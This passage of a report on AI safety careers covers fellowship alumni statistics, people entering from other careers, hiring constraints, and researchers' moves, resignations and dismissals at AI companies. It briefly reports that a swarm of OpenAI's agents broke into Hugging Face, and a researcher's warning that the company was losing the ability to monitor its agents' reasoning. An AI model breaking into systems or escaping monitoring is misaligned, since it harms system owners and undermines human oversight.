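MATS fellows also have less need to go elsewhere, because most of them continue into its own extension. According to MATS, the extension makes up about 60 per cent of the time fellows spend on the programme. An ERA fellow who wants more funded research usually has to apply somewhere else. If Clay had counted the extension as a second fellowship, MATS would have had by far the highest rate in the last column.

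Among the large groups, Talos alumni were the most likely to have done another fellowship. Nearly a third had done one, about as often before Talos as after it. The 33 per cent for IAPS represents only four people.

### Links between programmes

Clay also counted how many people had gone directly from one programme to another, in either direction. On the technical side, the strongest links were between MATS and three programmes that usually come earlier: SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). On the governance side, GovAI had equally strong links with ERA (13), IAPS (9) and Talos (7), even though it has only about half as many profiles as MATS.

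The links with MATS mostly join a junior programme to a senior one, as the funnel would suggest, although the published counts don't show how many people went the other way. But GovAI's links are with programmes that Clay places at the same level as GovAI, so people in governance seem to move sideways more often, unless GovAI is actually a stage above the others.

Some people move between technical research and governance. Clay found six direct moves between MATS and ERA, which takes both technical and governance fellows, and four between MATS and Talos. A more recent case is Severin Field, who wrote a master's thesis on interpretability and worked as an engineer at Intel. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists him as having recently completed MATS, so he moved from technical research into policy with his second fellowship.

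Clay's two sets of figures don't quite agree. His row for GovAI has 15 people with an earlier fellowship and 12 with a later one, which allows at most 27 direct moves into or out of GovAI if each person attended once, but his list of links has 33. The list also has nine people moving between IAPS and GovAI, although only four IAPS alumni had done another fellowship. Clay most likely filed some profiles under only one of the fellowships they mention. If so, the rates for individual programmes are too low, and small differences between them are not very informative. The overall 21.5 per cent should be more reliable, because it appears to count each person once.

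### Whether fellows come from outside the usual sequence

Clay was also surprised that only 12.4 per cent had done an earlier fellowship. He took this to mean that fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the "standard fellowship stream". If he is right, most people don't follow the funnel, at least at this stage.

Even a strict funnel would produce few fellows with earlier late-stage fellowships, because it would not send people through two fellowships at the same level. A better test is how many fellows had taken a course or done a junior programme, but LinkedIn is a poor source for that because, as Clay warns, people are much less likely to list junior programmes than senior ones. Someone with MATS on their profile may see little reason to keep listing a part-time project from two years earlier.

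Some common first steps into the field are not fellowships. Iyngkarran Kumar, a former fellow profiled by ERA in 2023, had taken the technical AI Safety Fundamentals course, organised a similar reading group at Durham University and written his dissertation on interpretability before he joined ERA. A count of earlier fellowships could easily put him among the outsiders, even though he had followed the funnel closely. Chris Leong, a fellow in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, had completed ARENA and a summer school on cooperative AI, taught on BlueDot's courses and led a project at AI Safety Camp. ERA's biographies name the kinds of programme that a LinkedIn profile may leave out, though they are not a random sample of fellows' histories.

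The share of fellows who had completed an earlier fellowship is probably higher among recent fellows, because someone who joined MATS in 2022 had few earlier programmes to choose from. Clay's published figures combine all years.

Other evidence gives his inference some support. GovAI welcomes experienced professionals as well as beginners, and its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* reports that some fellows chose projects in areas entirely new to them. PIBBSS reported that its 2024 fellows were more senior than previous fellows and that several early- and mid-career researchers had moved into AI safety through the programme. MATS encourages applications from people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook".

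So an earlier fellowship clearly isn't normally required to join one of these nine. Most fellows may still have had some preparation in AI safety, and Clay's data can't show how many had none.

### Whether a second fellowship is a setback

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, when he had chosen programmes that should lead to a job. The true share is probably higher, because his dataset includes current participants, who have not yet had time to take a next step. If 100 of the 647 were still on their fellowship, for example, the 72 who did another fellowship would be 13 per cent of the remaining 547.

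A member of MATS's staff replied that the finding matched the 10 per cent of each MATS cohort who had done MATS before. The staff member saw little harm in repeated fellowships and compared them to the internships undergraduates do in different fields or companies before they graduate. Another commenter described a fellowship as money and mentorship for changing career, which might take one person three months and another six. On this view, a second fellowship means only that the change took longer. A third commenter suggested, less favourably, that some people return mainly for the funding and would be better off with a grant.

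These arguments partly depend on whether the nine fellowships belong at the same stage. One former applicant thought MATS and GovAI expected more knowledge of the field than Pivotal, ERA and Talos. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists Apart with SPAR and AI Safety Camp as a part-time option that people can combine with a full-time job. Apart's applicants start with a three-day hackathon and may then be invited to a studio lasting four to six weeks. Without ERA and Apart, the share of people who did a later fellowship would fall from 11 to about 9 per cent. Many of the moves that Clay considered inefficient may therefore have been moves to more advanced fellowships.

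According to ERA's profile, Catherine Brewer moved from ERA to GovAI before her final year at Oxford, then joined MLAB, Redwood's training camp, while still an undergraduate. The move to GovAI looks like progress through the funnel, but whether that fellowship came too early or the training camp too late depends on what she wanted from each. The internship comparison seems a good one for a student with summers to fill, but it fits a 35-year-old who has given up a salary less well. Clay's figures don't separate the two groups.

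### How many still work in AI safety

Clay also estimated that about 80 per cent of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He produced the figures quickly, using AI tools to extract information from the profiles and his own judgement to decide who counted. One commenter found the percentage surprisingly high and asked for his definition. Clay replied that he "didn't have a formal definition and was eyeballing it a bit". He asks readers to treat the result as an indication of the right range.

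Clay defended his figure by pointing out that MATS had reported a similar share, but the two figures cover different groups. MATS's 80 per cent covers only alumni who graduated before 2025, which leaves out most people who were still on a recent extension. Clay's dataset includes current participants, who raised his percentage if he counted them as working in the field. He also agreed that it would be surprising if all nine programmes kept as many people in the field as MATS.

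The alumni Clay did not find on LinkedIn may differ from those he did. One commenter noticed that he had found only about half of MATS's alumni and suggested two reasons. Some might have left AI and dropped the fellowship from their profiles because employers elsewhere would not recognise the name, which would make the 80 per cent figure too high. Others might have become senior enough in AI safety to remove it and avoid unwanted messages, which would make the figure too low. The commenter thought the first explanation more likely, which seems right, since a well-known safety researcher loses little by keeping MATS on a profile.

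Another commenter asked how many alumni worked at the companies building the most advanced AI, and in which roles. Clay put the share at 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. He did not break this down by company or role, so the 30 could include people in policy or product jobs as well as those making models more capable. MATS said in a comment that it had eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 80 per cent of its alumni were in safety, about 10 per cent would be in capabilities, more than twice Clay's figure for all non-safety roles at these companies. Some MATS alumni may do capabilities work elsewhere, and MATS trains more engineers than the governance fellowships do.

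ERA's alumni page fits the finding about nonprofits, although ERA chose whom to feature. It lists 27 people who work on risks from advanced AI. Four are at government institutes in Britain and the United States, and most of the others are at research institutes and nonprofits. None is at a leading AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Such records also go out of date quickly. The list places Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a longer profile on the same page says she has since moved to Microsoft. Someone using only the list would count her as working for a nonprofit.

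Clay has not published the profiles because they contain personal information, but he shares them with people who explain how they want to use them. He suggested using them to find out how many alumni remain in the field one, two and three years after a fellowship, which would avoid mixing recent fellows with those who finished in 2022. Neither this analysis nor a later edition of the dataset seems to have appeared. The closest comparable source is the 2025 MATS alumni survey, which covers a single programme.

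## People who came from other careers

Lateral entrants come to AI safety work after an established career in another occupation or discipline. Clay's figures don't separate them from students on their first placement, and neither Coefficient Giving's surveys nor MATS's published statistics count them. The evidence comes from staff biographies, programmes that recruit outside computer science, and organisations that advise experienced professionals. It covers many people who now manage or support AI safety research, but fewer who clearly became researchers.

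### Staff biographies at MATS

MATS publishes short biographies of its staff, including nearly 30 research managers, who guide and coach its fellows. At least eight of these managers mention five or more years in another line of work. The table shows six of them and a member of the community team.

| Earlier work | Steps towards AI safety | Role at MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, 7 years | BlueDot course and AI Safety Camp, then a change of career in 2025 | Research manager |
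| User-experience researcher at Google, 12 years | Independent research from early 2024, teaching for BlueDot, mentoring for SPAR | Research manager |
| Senior software developer, 18 years | Doctorate in machine learning, an alignment course, AI Safety Camp, hackathons | Research manager |
| Actuary, 10 years | None mentioned | Research manager |
| US diplomat, 10 years | Training in AI policy | Senior research manager |
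| Structural engineer, 5 years, and later public-sector data projects | Heard Geoffrey Hinton speak at a Nobel event in 2024, then worked on a benchmark | Research manager |
| Product and programme manager at Intel and Microsoft, decades | Decided to switch in 2023, then joined a Stanford group and took two courses | Community team |

Several of these people took the same introductory courses as undergraduates, but ten or twenty years later in life. Where the biographies give dates, the change was fairly quick. By autumn 2026, the Google researcher had been in the field for about two and a half years and had done independent research, taught, mentored and become a manager. But the biographies cover only people whom MATS hired, and they omit how many applications each person made first.

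Most of these jobs are in research support rather than research itself. That may be because management experience transfers more easily than research experience. Zurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that research managers are especially hard to find, and argues that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. The former actuary had already built up an insurance pricing team and explained technical work to executives. MATS also employs far more research managers than an ordinary research group would, so its staff page is a poor guide to how many people in the field came from other careers.

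Two of the managers did technical safety work before becoming managers. Rich, who is based in London, came across AI safety through 80,000 Hours four months into a physics doctorate. He left the doctorate in early 2018 to become a software engineer. He took an AI safety course in 2024 and a bootcamp in 2025, then worked with Hobbhahn at MATS on ways to monitor AI models. He entered the field about seven years after first hearing of it, and spent much of that time as an engineer. Nik led the COVID data analytics team at New Zealand's Ministry of Health. He then built evaluations and test environments at EquiStamp, which did this work for Redwood Research and others, before he joined MATS.

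### Lateral entrants who did research

The PIBBSS fellowship pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors for about three months. Gabriel Weil was an assistant professor of law when he joined in 2023. He worked on a paper, since published, about using liability law to make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create, including uninsurable ones. Matthew Lutz, another 2023 fellow described by PIBBSS, had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants. He ran experiments to test whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks.

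The following year's fellows included Matthew A. Clarke, who moved from biomedical research into interpretability. According to PIBBSS, he found that the features researchers extract from a model's internal activity tend to appear together in uneven patterns rather than independently. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, extended the mathematics of singular learning theory, which some safety researchers use to study how models develop during training.

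Their earlier expertise helped them in different ways. Weil could apply his knowledge of liability law to AI fairly directly, while Clarke was trained in science and entered a subject with its own methods. Even closely related methods may need adapting. One 2023 fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability and that some may not be useful there.

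These cases show that people from law, biology and mathematics did funded safety research, but not that they all stayed in the field. Liokumovich planned to keep working with safety researchers and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in the subject. He could do both without leaving Toronto, so a search for people who changed employers would not find him.

Fabio Garcia, a US Marine Corps pilot with more than 800 flight hours, is a 2026 senior fellow at IAPS. In 2025 he held a fellowship at a joint MIT and Air Force programme, where he used AI agents to speed up the military's process for setting its requirements. His IAPS post is also a fellowship, so it is too early to tell whether he will make a career of policy research.

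### Numbers from programmes and advisers

The first PIBBSS fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows. By the organisers' approximate count, five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. PIBBSS judged that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Some fellows changed research direction or took jobs in the field, but PIBBSS did not publish how many.

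Before the PIBBSS fellowship, sceptics suspected that people from such different disciplines would be less likely to commit to AI safety for the long term. The organisers saw no sign of this when they wrote their review, but acknowledged that it was largely too early to tell. The fellowship had 18 fellows in 2023 and 12 in 2024, bringing the three-year total to 50. PIBBSS's reviews of those rounds also describe individual successes but give no figure for how many fellows stayed in the field.

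The organisation has since changed its name to Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. Its call for applicants to a winter round in Cape Town (PIBBSS, 2026) lists Anthropic, the UK institute, Oxford and Harvard among the places where past fellows have gone. The list doesn't show how many of the 50 fellows stayed in AI safety.

Many PIBBSS fellows were new to AI safety but early in their careers, so they gave up less by changing discipline than a 45-year-old who leaves a profession. The typical fellow in 2023 was finishing a doctorate or working as a postdoc, and had about three years more research experience than the 2022 fellows. PIBBSS had become more reluctant to accept people without graduate-level research experience after some of its first fellows struggled.

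High Impact Professionals runs a free six-week programme for people in mid-career or later. *Applications open for Impact Accelerator Program* reports that 79 of the 359 participants in the first seven rounds (22 per cent) had moved into "high-impact careers". These include founding charities, starting companies in order to donate the profits, and working at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. MATS is also among the destinations, but the announcement gives no separate number for AI safety. In a later annual review, High Impact Professionals removed a small number of career changes that it had counted before they were complete and that never took place.

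Successif, which advises professionals who want to work on AI risk, has held over 400 sessions with more than 200 mid-career or senior people. It doesn't report how many found jobs, but it describes some who did. One spoke to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. Another volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised for help, and was eventually invited to join an advisory board. Successif says some advisees keep the same occupation, such as machine-learning engineer or product manager, and change only the kind of organisation they work for.

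Grants can support people who give up a salary to retrain, but there is little evidence on how many experienced people receive one. Three of the 18 experienced professionals in the 2026 interviews with would-be entrants had obtained a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship. This is not a success rate, because the interviewers did not separate people who had found work from those still looking. One person who changed careers found the grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

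### A shortage of supervisors

Employers say they need experienced people. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical work. The main constraint he identified for MATS was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can guide only a few people before quality suffers, so an organisation may be unable to fill another junior post responsibly even when it has the money. Employers therefore look for people who can choose their own problems and contribute at once with little supervision.

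Experienced professionals from other fields often can't yet supervise alignment research. Suppose a nonprofit has two senior researchers who can each supervise three people, and it already employs six juniors. A woman who ran an engineering department of forty people applies. She knows how to manage people but has never designed an alignment experiment or judged whether its result matters. She would need supervision for her first year, and neither senior researcher can take on another person. The nonprofit can therefore have good reason to turn her down even if it is short of senior researchers.

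Employers told Teichman that the hardest skill to find was "research taste", meaning the ability to spot promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague they respected, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They placed little value on ordinary academic references because, one said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". People who come from other careers usually have referees from outside the field, which puts them at a disadvantage before anyone examines their work. A fellowship can give them a referee whom employers know, but some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently.

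Research experience in other fields seems to reduce this problem more than management experience does. In 2023 PIBBSS let a few fellows pursue their own projects without a mentor and concluded that this had worked. One mentor that year said a fellow had achieved nearly everything he could have hoped for with very little guidance. PIBBSS selected these fellows for their ability to work alone and chose which comments to publish, so these cases may be unusual. Still, they suggest some experienced scientists can become independent in AI safety fairly quickly.

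The largest AI companies also need senior software engineers to build safety measures into their products. A change that makes a model less likely to produce harmful answers must not make it worse at coding or following instructions, and engineers can learn to manage those trade-offs only inside such a company. The companies fill most of these jobs with engineers who already work for them and know their systems. Engineers elsewhere with as many years of experience may never see these jobs advertised.

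Automation may increase the demand for experience. Employers told Teichman that senior engineers were better than juniors at noticing when AI-written code was badly designed, and they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. This should help experienced software engineers who move into the field, though it would not give them research taste. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the forecasts in its similar 2024 report had held up.

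Teichman reports impressions and does not count how many employers held each view. MATS runs a fellowship, so it also has an interest in the finding that employers rely on fellowships to observe candidates. Zurek reached similar conclusions about senior researchers in 2026, but she drew heavily on Teichman's work and warns that much of the published material comes from MATS. She also cites BlueDot research that supports the same point.

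### Disagreement about what earlier careers are worth

Some newcomers think employers misjudge their former professions. One woman who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in American government, heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. She objected that public health workers constantly design responses to new problems without enough information or resources. She also noticed that employers preferred people from start-ups for many jobs, though other workplaces teach the same skills.

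Her experience differs from what governance employers told Teichman. They said that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government worked, and that much of this could be learned only by working there. They also valued the ability to accept partial victories and build relationships with opponents, which a long career in public service would normally require. Both accounts could be accurate, since Teichman held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, and the public health worker was describing general conversations rather than a particular vacancy. A hiring manager at a policy institute may value government experience that people at a technical nonprofit distrust.

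In the 2026 interviews with would-be entrants, three organisations said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Nine candidates did not know which signs of ability employers wanted. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team, more than they would have expected for a higher position in another industry. Seven candidates had reached a point where continuing felt unsustainable.

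One employer found that candidates with impressive CVs in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did well. That result supports testing people on real tasks more than preferring applicants from within the field. Another employer received 670 applications for a single post, which makes it hard to consider each unfamiliar career carefully.

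Most of these complaints concern operations, policy or communications jobs. For researchers, the closest equivalent is MATS's central grading for summer 2026, which marked down applicants whose research experience was far from the work they wanted to do. Judging people by how closely their experience matches the project, rather than by their ability, is reasonable for a programme lasting a few months but could be a poor way to fill a ten-year post.

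Zurek describes a similar difficulty in hiring for senior operations roles, where employers mostly have to choose between junior candidates who share the field's aims and experienced ones who don't. Her readers disputed a related claim, that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety and effective altruism. One reader pointed to environmental, labour and religious movements that have organised people for generations, and suggested that employers might be looking in the wrong places.

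Changing careers may not be the best choice, even for someone the field would welcome. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* is about Jim, an operations generalist who was ready to retire in 2024 but decided to keep working because he worried about human extinction. One reader thought he would do more good by staying in his career and donating money than by searching for a job. Another replied that the field was short of people with long leadership experience, and that Jim seemed to want to do the work himself.

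### Why surveys and programmes miss lateral entrants

Student groups are one of the main ways the field recruits, and they reach people before they start a career. Zurek notes that Kairos, which had only three employees until spring 2026, supports such groups on a large scale. She found no equivalent for experienced professionals that could reach as many people. Someone who reads about AI risk at 42 is therefore less likely to appear in the mailing lists and alumni records that researchers later use to find people to study. Coefficient Giving's surveys could easily miss such a person too, because of how the funder found its respondents.

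People who go straight into a job are even harder to trace. An engineer who has worked on a company's other products for ten years might move to its safety team without taking a course, applying for a fellowship or changing employer. Teichman's interviews suggest that this is a common way to fill the posts that turn safety research into working products. McAleese's headcount might include her, but he recorded where people worked, not what they had done before. Programme records would not include her, and her LinkedIn profile might show only a new job title at the same company.

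## Moves between employers, and breaks from the field

Well-known researchers' careers are the easiest to follow after their first safety job, because employers announce their appointments and many of them explain publicly why they moved. Each of the eight people in the table has led a safety team, research programme or organisation, and published sources are good enough to trace their employers into 2026. Because all eight are prominent, their moves don't show how often an ordinary engineer or policy researcher changes jobs, and the table necessarily excludes anyone who left the field early and didn't return.

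| Researcher | Field and highest degree | First safety post | Later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Statistical learning theory, doctorate | OpenAI (company) | Alignment Research Center (nonprofit), US AI Safety Institute (government) |
| Jan Leike | Reinforcement learning theory, doctorate | Future of Humanity Institute (university) | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic (companies) |
| Geoffrey Irving | Computer science, doctorate | OpenAI (company) | DeepMind (company), UK AI Security Institute (government), Resolution (nonprofit) |
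| Beth Barnes | Computer science, degree level unclear | OpenAI (company) | ARC Evals, which became METR (nonprofit) |
| Rohin Shah | Artificial intelligence, doctorate | CHAI (university) | Google DeepMind (company) |
| Chris Olah | Maths, no degree | Google Brain (company) | OpenAI, Anthropic (companies) |
| Neel Nanda | Pure maths, bachelor's | Anthropic (company) | Independent research, Google DeepMind (company) |
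| Daniel Murfet | Pure maths, formerly a tenured academic | Timaeus (nonprofit) | Resolution (nonprofit) |

Several rows involve a judgement about when safety work began. Shah started his Berkeley doctorate on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI mattered, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. Barnes studied computer science at Cambridge, according to CSER, a research centre there. METR's *Beth Barnes* records that she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, but her later work at OpenAI on safety targets is the first that clearly counts as safety work. Irving's earlier jobs included Pixar and Weta Digital, and LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists his screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*.

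Olah spent three years at Google Brain from 2015, according to Fortune (2026). His interpretability work there counts as safety research today, though under a stricter rule his safety career might start at OpenAI. The table leaves out Nanda's internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and CHAI, which 80,000 Hours describes. It also lists OpenAI as a company throughout, although OpenAI was still a nonprofit when Christiano joined in 2017.

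On these rules, the eight people made 15 moves after their first safety posts.

| From | To | Moves | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Company | 5 | Leike (twice), Olah (twice), Irving |
| Company | Nonprofit | 2 | Christiano, Barnes |
| University | Company | 2 | Leike, Shah |
| Company | Government | 1 | Irving |
| Company | Independent work | 1 | Nanda |
| Independent work | Company | 1 | Nanda |
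| Nonprofit | Government | 1 | Christiano |
| Government | Nonprofit | 1 | Irving |
| Nonprofit | Nonprofit | 1 | Murfet |

A third of the moves were from one company to another, and more than half of all moves were to a company. Nobody went back to a university. Seven of the eight people had worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, so part of this pattern comes from the small number of employers with large safety teams when these people were building their careers. Adding two or three professors to the list could change the pattern a good deal.

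Like the people in the first-person accounts, several of these eight are closely connected. Nanda worked under Olah at Anthropic, Irving hired Barnes at OpenAI, and Barnes set up her evaluation team inside the centre Christiano had founded. Irving's and Murfet's latest moves were both part of the founding of Resolution.

### Christiano, Barnes and the way back to OpenAI

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. He also founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to a PrivacyTools copy of Wikipedia's METR article, Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to form ARC's evaluation division, ARC Evals, which became the independent organisation METR in December 2023. The count leaves out the change from ARC Evals to METR because Barnes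 kept doing the same work in the same sector.

The working relationship with OpenAI continued after the departure. METR has tested OpenAI's models before release, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI brought it in to investigate how a swarm of the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models.

Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he stayed as a senior technical adviser. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company.

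He has kept the government role but will take no part in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluations. The second restriction is larger, because NIST first described evaluating models as the centre of the job. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board.

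The appointment isn't among the 15 moves because a board seat is not a research post. But it brings him back to OpenAI five years after he left, and it means he holds roles in a charity and a government body at the same time. A record that lists only one employer per person would have to omit one of them.

### Irving's move into government and out again

After eight years in industry, Irving decided that technical safety research was progressing too slowly. He told TIME that AI companies could not easily put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to, so he would work on coordination instead. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that people often ask him about the decision because they are considering something similar.

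When Irving left DeepMind for the UK institute, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. The research he cared about seemed to belong inside companies, which have the most advanced models and the most computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls this view "a bad take". Outsiders could do more than he had thought, partly because safety teams inside companies tend to settle on a narrow set of approaches.

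His work changed a great deal while he stayed at the institute. At first he spent about 80 per cent of his advisory time on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and the rest on other work. By the end, he spent 20 per cent on alignment and 80 per cent on questions from across the institute's research teams. He became chief scientist during this period.

Irving then left the institute, which he called his favourite job to date, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. His choice of what to do next had more to do with his views on research. He and colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, founded Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory, experiments and heavy use of AI to automate research. Murfet had already given up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

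The founders considered joining an AI company and decided against it for two main reasons. If they find that alignment is harder than people hope, they expect to be freer to say so from outside. They also think that even researchers who join a company to try something different tend to get drawn into its urgent work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving traced his disagreement with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to discussions at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected good behaviour learned in training to carry over as models grew, and Irving was less sure. He suggested there may be an "evaporative cooling effect", in which doubters leave companies and the people who remain become more confident. This is plausible, but his only example is his own career.

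New organisations also take experienced people from existing ones. At least three of Resolution's founders came from the UK institute and four from Timaeus, and more staff from both were due to follow. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, equal to 7–13 per cent of the 600 technical workers McAleese counted in 2025. Its founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of people able to start new research groups. They don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring.

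A $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving makes this rapid expansion possible. After the grant, Resolution advertised salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, though it said it could not match the shares that the leading AI companies offer.

### Counting moves across the wider field

Another senior researcher, an Oxford professor, also joined the UK institute from outside government. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reported the appointment together with Irving's. Tom Reed, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, also left the institute for a nonprofit. He had tested models there before their release, then worked at GovAI, and now hosts podcasts. His move to podcasting took him out of research but kept him close to the field.

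A few examples like these can't establish how many people move in each direction. McAleese's headcount shows how many people work for each employer, but an institute with 50 staff in two successive years could have kept all 50 or replaced 20 of them. Bo and colleagues' survey shows that most of its respondents worked in universities, but not how many had come from a company or would later join one.

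Another 80,000 Hours interviewer, introducing Nanda, estimated that he had mentored about 50 people in four years, that seven of them now did important work at frontier AI companies, and that several had important government or regulatory roles. The estimate covers only one person's mentees and doesn't include where they worked before or what the rest are doing. None of these sources gives a sound estimate of how many people move between sectors.

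Publications could provide a better one. A researcher might list everyone who wrote a safety paper in 2022 and record the employer named on each person's later papers. This would work fairly well for academics and for scientists at companies that publish, but it would lose track of people like Reed, who stopped doing research, and of officials whose work stays inside government. Employers usually remove people from staff pages when they leave. Saving copies of those pages every six months would show departures, but finding out where people went would still take a search for each name.

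### Leaving the work without leaving the company

Some people leave safety work but stay with the same employer. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. In July 2024 it removed the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, and reportedly moved him to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the change after he announced it on LinkedIn. He wrote that he was "back to building" after many years in management.

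An OpenAI spokesperson said that Candela would probably stay involved in preparedness, so even he may not have left that work completely. Neither change would appear in a dataset of employers. If Candela had not updated his LinkedIn profile, outsiders might have kept counting him as head of the team for months.

It can be just as hard to tell whether someone who changes company is still working on safety. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined the start-up Thinking Machines the following February. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety, left in November 2024 and also went to Thinking Machines. Their moves there don't show how much of their time they spend on safety. The answer is clearer for Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how its chatbot should respond to people in mental distress. Field, in *An OpenAI safety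 research lead departed for Anthropic*, reported that she had joined Anthropic's alignment team.

### Resignations over safety

Leike's latest move followed a public dispute. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Filan (2023) had interviewed him in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, soon after OpenAI put him in joint charge of a new team for making smarter-than-human AI systems safe. Before OpenAI, he held a six-month postdoctoral fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*, and then spent four years at DeepMind.

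By the end of May 2024 Leike was at Anthropic, where he now co-leads the Alignment Science team, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*. OpenAI lost a senior safety researcher when he resigned, but he continued the same kind of work at a competitor. A group of researchers had founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI over concerns about how it was governed. Olah was one of them, so one of his two moves between companies was part of that departure.

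Leike was one of several people to leave OpenAI's safety staff that year. William Saunders, one of the Nonlinear interviewees, had moved from the nonprofit Ought to OpenAI, where he helped manage the superalignment work. He resigned because he thought the company's culture made thorough safety testing difficult. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and alignment, left after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have restricted what he could say. People who signed such agreements could not speak as freely, so published reasons for leaving come disproportionately from people willing to give something up to explain themselves.

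More people resigned publicly in 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, quit with a letter describing how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate users, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before he was due to receive his shares, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself.

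Late that month, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson as saying that his departure had "become something of a cliché". Robinson complained that the industry's culture is careless even about ordinary risks. Mowshowitz adds that Robinson isn't especially worried about AI causing human extinction.

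These reports don't give a count of safety researchers who quit. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* places Coxon in a series of resignations by "safety-focused researchers", but also says he specialised in pretraining. He worked on capabilities and left over safety concerns. Hitzig's stated objection was to advertising, and Robinson mainly wrote reports on safety work. Of these four, only Sharma clearly led safety research.

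Resigning from a company is not the same as leaving the field. Leike, the clearest example in these reports of a quick return, took another safety post within weeks. News coverage usually ends with the resignation, so learning what the others do next requires a later search.

### Three dismissals with disputed causes

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said an internal investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

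The three dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company told him, only in person and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.

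OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three researchers' CVs will show only an end date for these jobs, as they would after a resignation or the end of a contract.

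The number of dismissals is hard to interpret even without the dispute. Three people would be a fifth of the 15 technical safety staff McAleese listed at OpenAI in 2025, but 3 per cent if the true staff count is 100. Calculating an exit rate requires a reliable count of the people who could have left, and no company named here has published one.

### Leave, illness and the end of a grant

Ordinary breaks attract much less attention. Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the UK institute in April 2024. In between, he travelled with his family, wandered around London and worked on interval arithmetic, which uses ranges of numbers instead of single values. The break carried little risk because he already had the next job. He might never have mentioned it if he had not written about leaving the institute.

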